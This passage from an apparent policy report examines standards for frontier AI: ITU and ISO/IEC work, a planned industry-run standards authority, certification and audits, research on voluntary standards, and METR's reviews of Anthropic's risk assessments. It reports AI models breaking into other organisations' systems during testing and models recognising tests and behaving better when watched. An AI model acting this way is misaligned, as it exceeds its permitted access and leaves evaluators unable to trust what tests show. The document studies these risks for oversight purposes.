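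This could turn a good text into a full international standard within a year. It also gives whoever wrote the text a large advantage, because countries that took no part can do little more than accept or reject it. An industry body could apply for recognition, so AI companies might be able to write the text themselves.

NIST's *Zero Drafts* save drafting time, but a standard still has to go through every vote. The rulebook already encourages proposers to supply a first draft, and a good one lets experts start by correcting a text instead of writing one. Experts from other countries are free to rewrite the draft, and are more likely to if it reads like American policy, so the time saved depends on how much of the text they accept.

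### The ITU's group on agents and the joint work of the three bodies

*UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ITU started work on agents on 9 July 2026 by setting up a focus group at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. The ITU usually uses focus groups to gather experts before a formal standard exists. This one is supposed to develop frameworks for agents that people can recognise as agents, that act within limits, and remain answerable to the people they act for. One concern is that agents could impersonate people or make decisions nobody authorised.

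A focus group can begin quickly because it does not have to agree on a standard, but ITU members would still have to turn its work into a formal recommendation. The group's subject also differs from pre-release testing. A reliable way to identify an agent would help a bank decide whether to accept the agent's instructions, but it would not show whether the underlying model can help someone make a weapon.

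If SC 42 takes up agents too, there could be two sets of terms and requirements. ISO, IEC and the ITU try to avoid such duplication by sharing lists of newly proposed projects, as in a July notice from ISO (2026). In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states called on standards organisations to work together on AI standards that uphold safety and human rights, according to ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*.

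The three organisations responded with a joint statement at a summit in Seoul in December 2025. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* lists four commitments: to take account of how AI systems interact with people and society, to study the links between standards and human rights, to include more kinds of people in standards work, and to cooperate with the public and private sectors on building AI skills. These commitments could improve participation, which NIST found to be poor in its consultation. They do not settle which organisation should write standards for agents or set a date for a standard on frontier models.

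### Three ways to involve the safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that government safety institutes should help write standards because they combine technical expertise with public authority and can bring companies and researchers together. It compares three groups in which the institutes could do this on responsiveness (how quickly a group can write and revise standards) and legitimacy (how widely others would trust those standards).

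| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

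The Seoul signatories would write standards for themselves and could submit them to SC 42 later, but most of their institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff. Work with China would concentrate on standards that build trust. It would need strong political support, and the main obstacle would be American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies. SC 42 would be the easiest option because it already exists. The institutes would advise their national bodies on SC 42's work or supply experts to its working groups.

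Some of the ratings are open to dispute. The paper rates SC 42's expertise as low because its members are general standards organisations that lack deep knowledge of AI. But those organisations consult outside experts, many of whom work for AI companies. The greater danger may be that the committee depends on those companies for expertise, and the paper also warns of industry capture. Institutes could help by giving national bodies advice from people who do not work for a developer.

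Interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, is also an odd choice for SC 42. NIST put it among the subjects that need significant foundational work before anyone can write standards, and a broad committee with limited expertise is unlikely to do that work well.

The most important disagreement is over thresholds. The paper assigns the job of setting them to the Seoul signatories because countries with similar values are more likely to accept the same level of risk. This makes sense as long as the signatories apply the thresholds only to themselves. If they later submitted the thresholds to SC 42, just over a quarter of the votes could block the text.

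A test method has better prospects. Once the institutes had tried it, a national body could propose it to SC 42 as a technical specification, and countries that disagree about acceptable risk could still support it. The US government, which the paper expected to take part in all three groups, did not sign the Paris Declaration, but the American national body could still vote for such a specification in SC 42.

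## Standards bodies run by AI companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a group provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The new ISO and IEC rulebook lets an industry group submit a finished text, and this group could write one. It could work much faster than SC 42 and draw on people who build frontier models, but the companies would be writing rules that they have to follow themselves.

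### What the three companies are planning

The plan grew out of Hassabis's July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of the funding, and the federal government would oversee the body's work. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above set thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Developers would at first voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

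*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that even David Sacks saw merit in it. Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The White House considered a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026), and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

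OpenAI has confirmed its work on a standards body only in outline. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Six days later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

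The rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A Chinese account of that report, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned functions:

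- **Testing before release:** supporting tests by outside organisations.
- **Incident reporting:** setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- **Auditors:** deciding what qualifies a person or firm to audit a developer.
- **Earlier pledges:** spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.

Work on earlier pledges would provide the first step missing from NIST's 2024 plan. For the novice trial, the authority could decide how many people must take part and how testers should draw out the model's abilities. It could also set a common pass mark, although nobody has reported that it intends to.

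The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests itself. CAISI already tests frontier models, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted the authority to add its own tests, but had not agreed how to divide the work with CAISI. This is a change for OpenAI. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had called for a stronger CAISI as the government's main institution for frontier safety. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

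Membership is also open. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* lists the forum's aims as advancing safety research and evaluations and building a public library of solutions to support best practices and standards. The forum also started a research fund of more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The new authority would be closer to a supervisor, since it could take part in testing and decide who may audit. One sceptical person who had worked with the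 forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched the authority. People discussed as possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. The September accord requires the three companies to engage outside auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose auditors before the authority has qualified any.

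### OpenAI's proposals for international standards

OpenAI made two sets of international proposals in September. Lehane's statement called for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk, keeping humans in control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. On 23 September, Altman told a UN Security Council meeting that countries needed common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, as well as fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). He also asked for secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new weaknesses.

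A standard for measuring capabilities would specify details such as how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task. Classifying incidents requires agreement on which events count and how serious each one is. Nuclear regulators do this with a seven-level international scale. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, so one company might report an attempted break-in by its model while another reports only successful ones.

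Lehane's statement contains a first attempt at a definition. A developer would have to notify another organisation in writing if, during development or evaluation, its model bypassed that organisation's security without authorisation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. An assessor could apply most of this, although companies would argue over "materially". A failed attack would not count, even though it might reveal just as much about the model.

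Others at the UN meeting made similar proposals. Amodei proposed global standards for testing for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying states of serious incidents. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident. As far as the reports show, none of them proposed a pass mark. OpenAI wants shared rules on when to stop but has not published a figure that would trigger them.

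In a July article in the *Financial Times*, Altman had proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. This would give allies an incentive to accept an American standard, but it would also make a country's access to frontier models depend on a forum in which American companies would have great influence.

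### Comparison with FINRA and INPO

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and watches the market for manipulation. It is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026)). Its power comes from public law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel members, and expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

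The planned authority would have no legal power to make developers join and no federal overseer. Its enforcement powers remain unknown, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies could agree by contract to pay fines, but a company that objected to a fine could leave, and an expelled company could keep selling its models.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more encouraging precedent because it became influential without FINRA's legal powers. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work, and give the plant a grade that the public does not see.

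Three pressures made operators take these reviews seriously. Chief executives learned in private how their plants compared with others, which embarrassed those at the bottom. The industry's own insurer used the grades in setting premiums. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

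| Source of pressure | FINRA | INPO | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law for almost all brokers | Voluntary, but all nuclear operators belong | Voluntary, with rules undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Poor grades, higher insurance costs | None announced |
| Government | SEC oversees it | NRC separately regulates the plants | No oversight planned |

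The authority could copy INPO's private comparisons quite easily. AI companies also share some of the nuclear industry's common interest, because a disaster at one could bring strict regulation for all. But AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, while American nuclear operators mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by showing one another their mistakes. INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator, the NRC, which the authority lacks. The government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but a company cannot protect itself from such an order by earning a good grade.

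Secret grades would also be as little use to foreign regulators as the NSA's classified threshold.

### Objections and the supporters' replies

The most common objection is that the largest companies would capture the standards body. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In the novice trial, those companies could set the pass mark just low enough for their own next models to pass. They could also require thousands of participants, which small companies can't afford. Either choice would look like a purely technical decision to an outsider.

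FINRA's history gives this worry some support, even though the SEC oversees FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find occasional fines cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it labelled none, while a consulting firm that advises on investor lawsuits thought it should have labelled at least 13.

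Supporters reply that a body without the companies would lack expertise, because few people elsewhere know how to test a frontier model properly. Hassabis would add independent experts and open-source representatives to the board. FINRA has gone further, with more public governors than industry ones, and still draws complaints about industry influence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest dividing the funding instead. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and guarantee access to their models, public-interest organisations would run the evaluations, and only non-industry money would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". This seems a better protection than board seats, since the companies could supply their knowledge without paying the people who write the definitions. The plan needs a donor or government to fund that work,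 and nobody has reported that the authority has one.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a more specific complaint, which is that they may have no part in drafting standards that later apply to them. They could not follow a rule that required them to monitor every user or withdraw a model after an incident, because they lose control of the model once people have copied it. Lehane replies that frontier rules should cover only a few well-resourced laboratories, and that most open models compete on cost and control. He also expects open models to approach today's frontier, so the exemption may not protect their developers for long. There is a good safety argument for testing open models more strictly before release, since nobody can recall them, but that is a reason to include their developers in drafting the standards.

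Competition law could limit what the authority does. US law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint decision to delay new models might count as such an agreement. Courts are more lenient towards genuine standard-setting, and a 2004 law reduces the damages that standards organisations can face. That law covers only organisations with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, so an authority run by three companies might not qualify. The law also does not protect the companies that take part. Publishing a test method is fairly safe, but coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis includes among the body's possible tasks, is much riskier. Federal oversight would also help, since courts have often protected securities self-regulators from competition claims because the SEC supervises them.

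The last objection is that nobody elected these companies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and Lehane describes industry standards as a complement to law. Bengio accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons but wants independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

Supporters answer this objection mainly by arguing that company-run bodies can move faster. The American testing framework is still secret, Congress has passed no frontier safety law, and an SC 42 project can take three years or more. Hassabis thinks the body he proposes could update its tests every quarter. Speed is a good reason to let companies draft test methods and incident forms now, but not to let them set the pass mark. Without a deadline for handing the work over to a public authority, the temporary arrangement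 could easily become permanent.

### Wheeler's proposal to the G7

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wanted governments to accept the companies' offer but change its terms. His Brookings article, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), appeared on 1 July, two weeks after Hassabis and Altman asked the Evian summit for common standards. Wheeler thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid different rules in every country, and that G7 leaders could use this as leverage.

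He proposed that governments and civil society join the companies in writing the standards, with governments overseeing the process. He also proposed making the standards enforceable, as the Basel rules for banks and the FATF rules on money laundering became in practice.

Wheeler would also extend standards beyond technical matters, such as the protocols that connect models to other software, to how companies treat others. His examples of these behavioural standards include giving application developers fair access to models and computing power, and auditing companies' conduct. These would do more to promote competition than to prevent a biological attack, but the same procedure could produce a rule on testing for dangerous capabilities.

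The proposal addresses the objection about public mandate better than the three companies' plan, but it is less clear about who would punish a company. The G7 cannot fine anyone, so each member would need a national regulator with that power, and the United States has shown little interest in creating one. The companies' reported plans include neither of Wheeler's changes.

### How an industry text could enter ISO or a law

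If the authority published a method for the novice trial, it could apply to SC 42 for recognition and then submit the method for adoption. Recognition needs a two-thirds majority, so if 34 countries voted, 12 could block it. Countries whose developers had no say in the method would have a reason to vote against it.

This can become contentious, as it did with Microsoft's Office document format. Ecma International, an industry association, put the format through the old fast-track procedure. The format failed its first vote in 2007 and passed in 2008 after revisions. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. A safety standard that began with a similar fight would have trouble winning trust. The authority could instead give its method to the American national body, which could propose it as an ordinary first draft. That would take longer but let experts from other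 countries change it.

A government could require the method in a purchasing contract or cite it in a law without waiting for ISO. Hassabis's proposal would have required models to pass the tests before release in the United States, which would bind foreign developers who wanted American customers. Kahn compares this with drug safety, where many countries rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. He adds that the rule would not cover a model that a government built for its own military.

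Foreign governments could cite the method too, but Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to treat an American industry body as the judge of international standards, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start. Any government that cites the text must also choose between a fixed version, which will become outdated, and the latest version, which would let the companies change the law by revising their own document.

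## Checking compliance, and whether voluntary standards change behaviour

A standard, whether written by SC 42 or by companies, does little good if nobody can tell which companies follow it. In older industries, auditors inspect companies and other organisations inspect the auditors. AI developers can already get this kind of audit, but it covers how they manage their work rather than how their models behave.

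### How a certificate gets its authority

Any company can declare that it meets a standard, and the declaration is worth about as much as the company's reputation. Customers who want more can ask for a certificate from an independent certifier, which IEC (2025) classifies as third-party conformity assessment. ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but they do not certify anyone. The work falls to others:

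1. **The company** sets up its management system, audits itself and hires a certifier.
2. **The certifier** reads the company's procedures, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.
3. **An accreditation body** examines the certifier, partly by watching its auditors at work. Britain's is UKAS, and the best-known American one is ANAB.
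4. **Accreditation bodies in different countries** evaluate one another and agree to treat certificates issued under each other's supervision as equally reliable. The International Accreditation Forum ran this arrangement for decades, until it merged with its counterpart for laboratories in 2026.

Anthropic (2025) announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman Compliance issued it, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*. ANAB accredits Schellman. If the arrangement covers this type of certificate and Japan's accreditation body has joined it, a bank in Tokyo can rely on the certificate without sending its own auditors to California.

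A regulator in Tokyo does not have to accept it, though, because the arrangement binds only the accreditation bodies. The ICC has called for mutual recognition in AI standards because companies otherwise pay for similar checks in several countries.

### The rules for auditors

Certifiers of every kind of management system follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, under which the people who audit a company cannot also decide whether to certify it. A certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems at all, and it must wait at least two years after carrying out a company's internal audits before certifying that company's system.

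ISO/IEC 42006, which SC 42 wrote and ISO and IEC published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers. Its table of contents lists conflicts of interest, what auditors must know, how long an audit must take, and when a certifier should suspend or withdraw a certificate (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies use the same document to assess certifiers (ISO, 2025). BSI, the British standards body, says the extra rules are needed because this is a new certification market whose staff need specific competence criteria (*BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

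Anthropic got its certificate six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the first audit could not have followed the finished text, though later audits can.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that, when the auditors visited, the organisation's management system met the standard for the activities named on the certificate, and that the auditors found enough evidence that staff were following it. It does not show that any particular model is safe.

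For the novice trial on biological weapons, an auditor could ask for the procedure that requires the trial, the name of the person responsible, and records showing that it took place before release. The auditor would not repeat the trial or judge whether the company's pass mark was strict enough.

Auditors also look at only a sample of the records. If a developer has released 40 model versions and skipped the trial for four of them, an auditor who picks five versions at random will miss all four with probability

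(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.57

A single untested release could be the dangerous one, so an auditor would have to check them all.

Several frontier developers hold certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes one, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it has one from Schellman. Microsoft has announced one for its 365 Copilot products, and Google one that covers Gemini in its office software. OpenAI probably has one too. Stackposture, a site that tracks companies' security credentials, listed one for OpenAI in June 2026, but the announcement on OpenAI's own trust portal is about ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It is not clear whether Meta or xAI holds one. A certificate for an office assistant may not cover the training of the model underneath, so buyers need to read the scope of each one.

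At least one of the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems happened while Anthropic was certified. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January 2026, and explains that an outside partner had built the tests and that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. This does not make the certificate false, because a company can have a sound testing procedure and still miss a partner's mistake.

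### What happened in other industries

Researchers have studied voluntary standards for pollution and product quality for more than 25 years. Their main difficulty is that firms choose whether to join. If cleaner firms are more likely to seek certification, certified firms will look cleaner even when certification changes nothing, so a good study has to compare firms that were similar before certification.

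The most discouraging results come from Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accidents. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each facility's reported releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size and industry. Members' facilities improved more slowly than those of non-members. At that time the association did not require outside audits and had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

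Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a slightly longer period. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But they also found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of roughly two-thirds.

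The difference between the two results fits Cihon's account of enforced standards. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the firm benefits from good advice on preventing one, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Similarly, the theft of a model's weights hurts its developer directly, while most victims of a biological attack would be strangers. Voluntary standards may therefore do more to improve security at AI companies than to prevent misuse of their models.

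ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, has a better record. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for each facility's past emissions, its record of obeying the law and its reasons for seeking a certificate. A companion study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that certified facilities spent about 25 fewer days a year in breach of air pollution rules.

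Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001 a "weak sword" because it requires outside audits but does not make the results public or punish firms that fall short. They think the audits were enough to stop many firms from neglecting their promises. However, every facility in the study also had to obey the Clean Air Act, and government inspectors could fine violators. Certification may have worked partly because it helped firms avoid those fines, and AI developers in most places face no such inspectors.

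ISO/IEC 42001 is probably most similar to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which has much the same structure and also lets firms set their own targets. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Safety, which was not the purpose of the standard, barely changed. Adopters became slightly more likely to report no injuries that qualified for compensation, but the total cost of injuries did not change.

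Averages like these hide large differences between certified firms. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the system was ceremonial, with staff preparing records for the auditor that had little to do with their daily work. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly performed better than those that did so superficially. Buyers cannot tell from the certificate alone how thoroughly a facility has implemented the standard.

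### Why some programmes worked

Outside audits seem to help, but a lot depends on who pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did according to independent measurements.

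For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. The audits were required by law, not voluntary, so a regulator was reading the reports. The study still shows that a nominally independent auditor can be close to useless when the company being audited chooses and pays them.

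Penalties matter as well. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed 172 certified firms in China and found that they followed the quality standard more closely when customers monitored them and were likely to punish lapses. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four American trade association programmes. More polluting firms tended to join Responsible Care, perhaps because they had the most to gain from its good name, while cleaner firms tended to join the forestry programme, whose association had expelled members for not complying.

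| Programme | Who checked | What a firm risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | The members themselves | Very little | Slower improvement than non-members |
| ISO 14001 in the United States | Outside auditors whom the firm paid | Its certificate, and fines under separate laws | Larger cuts in emissions |
| ISO 9001 in California | Outside auditors whom the firm paid | Its certificate and some customers | Faster growth, same injury costs |
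| Gujarat, existing system | Auditors whom the plant chose and paid | Action by the regulator | Most breaches went unreported |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Randomly assigned auditors with central pay | Action by the regulator | More honest reports, less pollution |

These programmes differ in too many ways for the table to prove that any one feature caused the results. Only the Gujarat results come from an experiment, and that experiment changed several things at once. But the pattern is reasonably consistent, and also fits the nuclear operators' institute, INPO, whose reviews mattered because insurers and a regulator backed them.

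By this measure the White House accord looks weak. Its signatories must hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but those auditors will work for the companies they audit and report to the companies' boards, much as in Gujarat before the reform. The companies could fix part of this themselves by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the auditors, and having a second team repeat a random sample of tests, though penalties are harder to arrange without a government.

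### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, goes further than a certifier because it examines a developer's claims about risk. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a long assessment of the dangers from its own models. On misalignment, the report argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

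Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

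The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not check whether Anthropic had left anything out, and they did not inspect the models or the company's logs. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator with only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

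Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, so the conclusion that the risk was low appeared alongside serious criticism, which a certificate cannot provide. However, if a model is considered safe mainly because its capabilities are weak, that reason stops applying as models improve, and a review from October provides little evidence about a model released the following spring.

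### Access and what the public can see

METR's access has varied between reviews. In a 2025 pilot, it saw an unredacted draft and received further non-public evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). The October 2026 review had no such follow-up. Meanwhile, another METR team was working inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and that it held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

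METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

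So the team with deeper access saw far more but could show readers less of it. Anthropic has a fair reason to protect valuable research methods, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement where the evidence matters most. Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks competitors could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one.

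Even full access would not settle which threshold applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The August report also lists changes to Anthropic's thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An auditor checking a company against its own thresholds needs to record which version was in force at the time.

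### Tests that models can outgrow or recognise

Financial auditors work from accounting rules that took decades to settle. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She thinks it is too early to talk mainly about verification, and that evaluators should spend their time producing evidence. The safety institutes' joint tests support her view, since they are still turning up basic differences in method. Her argument applies less to the novice trial, where the method is fairly clear and the dispute is mostly about the pass mark.

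Capability tests can also fail to find the limit of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find that limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, and METR could not set an upper limit. It relied on other information, including some from Anthropic, to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. An auditor with only a fixed list of tasks would have seen a high score but could not have told how much more the model could do.

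The other difficulty is that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly on this point in its March review of an earlier company report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report lists this problem among the limitations of its own assessment.

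Volkswagen's diesel engines similarly passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls up. Researchers uncovered the fraud by measuring emissions on the road. Auditors of AI could likewise examine records of ordinary use, if the company keeps them and lets outsiders read them. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so investigators could find it and prove what it did. A model can learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it, and investigators would find no line of code that reveals this.

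### Too few auditors, with too little independence

Few people can do this work, and many of them work for the developers or know people who do. A certifier can fairly quickly train auditors to inspect management records, but it would struggle to find enough people who could tell whether a company had tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability. If every signatory of the accord wanted a team like METR's at the same time, there would probably not be enough qualified people.

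Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to give up an audit.

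Gyges is right about authority, since a bank's supervisor is backed by law while METR relies on an agreement with Anthropic. Whether METR is independent is harder to judge. It took no payment for its work at Anthropic and has published findings critical of the company. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

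METR's reviews have also had some effect. Anthropic prepared revised versions of the February report and the sabotage report while METR was reviewing them. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic also found the January 2026 break-in, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An outside reviewer with no power to punish a company can evidently get it to look harder at its own records if the company is willing, but METR has no way to compel an unwilling one.

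## How national and EU laws make voluntary standards binding

METR depends on developers' goodwill for access, but a legislature can order a developer to open its records. Lawmakers usually attach legal consequences to an existing text rather than design technical tests themselves, and the way they attach them determines who controls the requirement afterwards.

### Five ways to give a standard legal force

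The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is to copy its text into law. California and South Korea, for example, now use the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as the revoked Executive Order 14110. Anyone can read the copied text for free, and only public authorities can change it. But the text goes out of date. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, legislators will have to amend every law that contains the threshold.

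A law can instead name a standard and require people to follow it. EU tobacco rules, for example, require manufacturers to measure tar and nicotine with ISO methods. The smoking machines in those tests leave the filter's ventilation holes open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips, so the machines record less tar than people inhale. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged the method, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the law in 2022. A law on the novice trial for biological weapons could have the same flaw. If it named a method that left the model's refusals switched on, every developer could comply while their models looked safer than they are.

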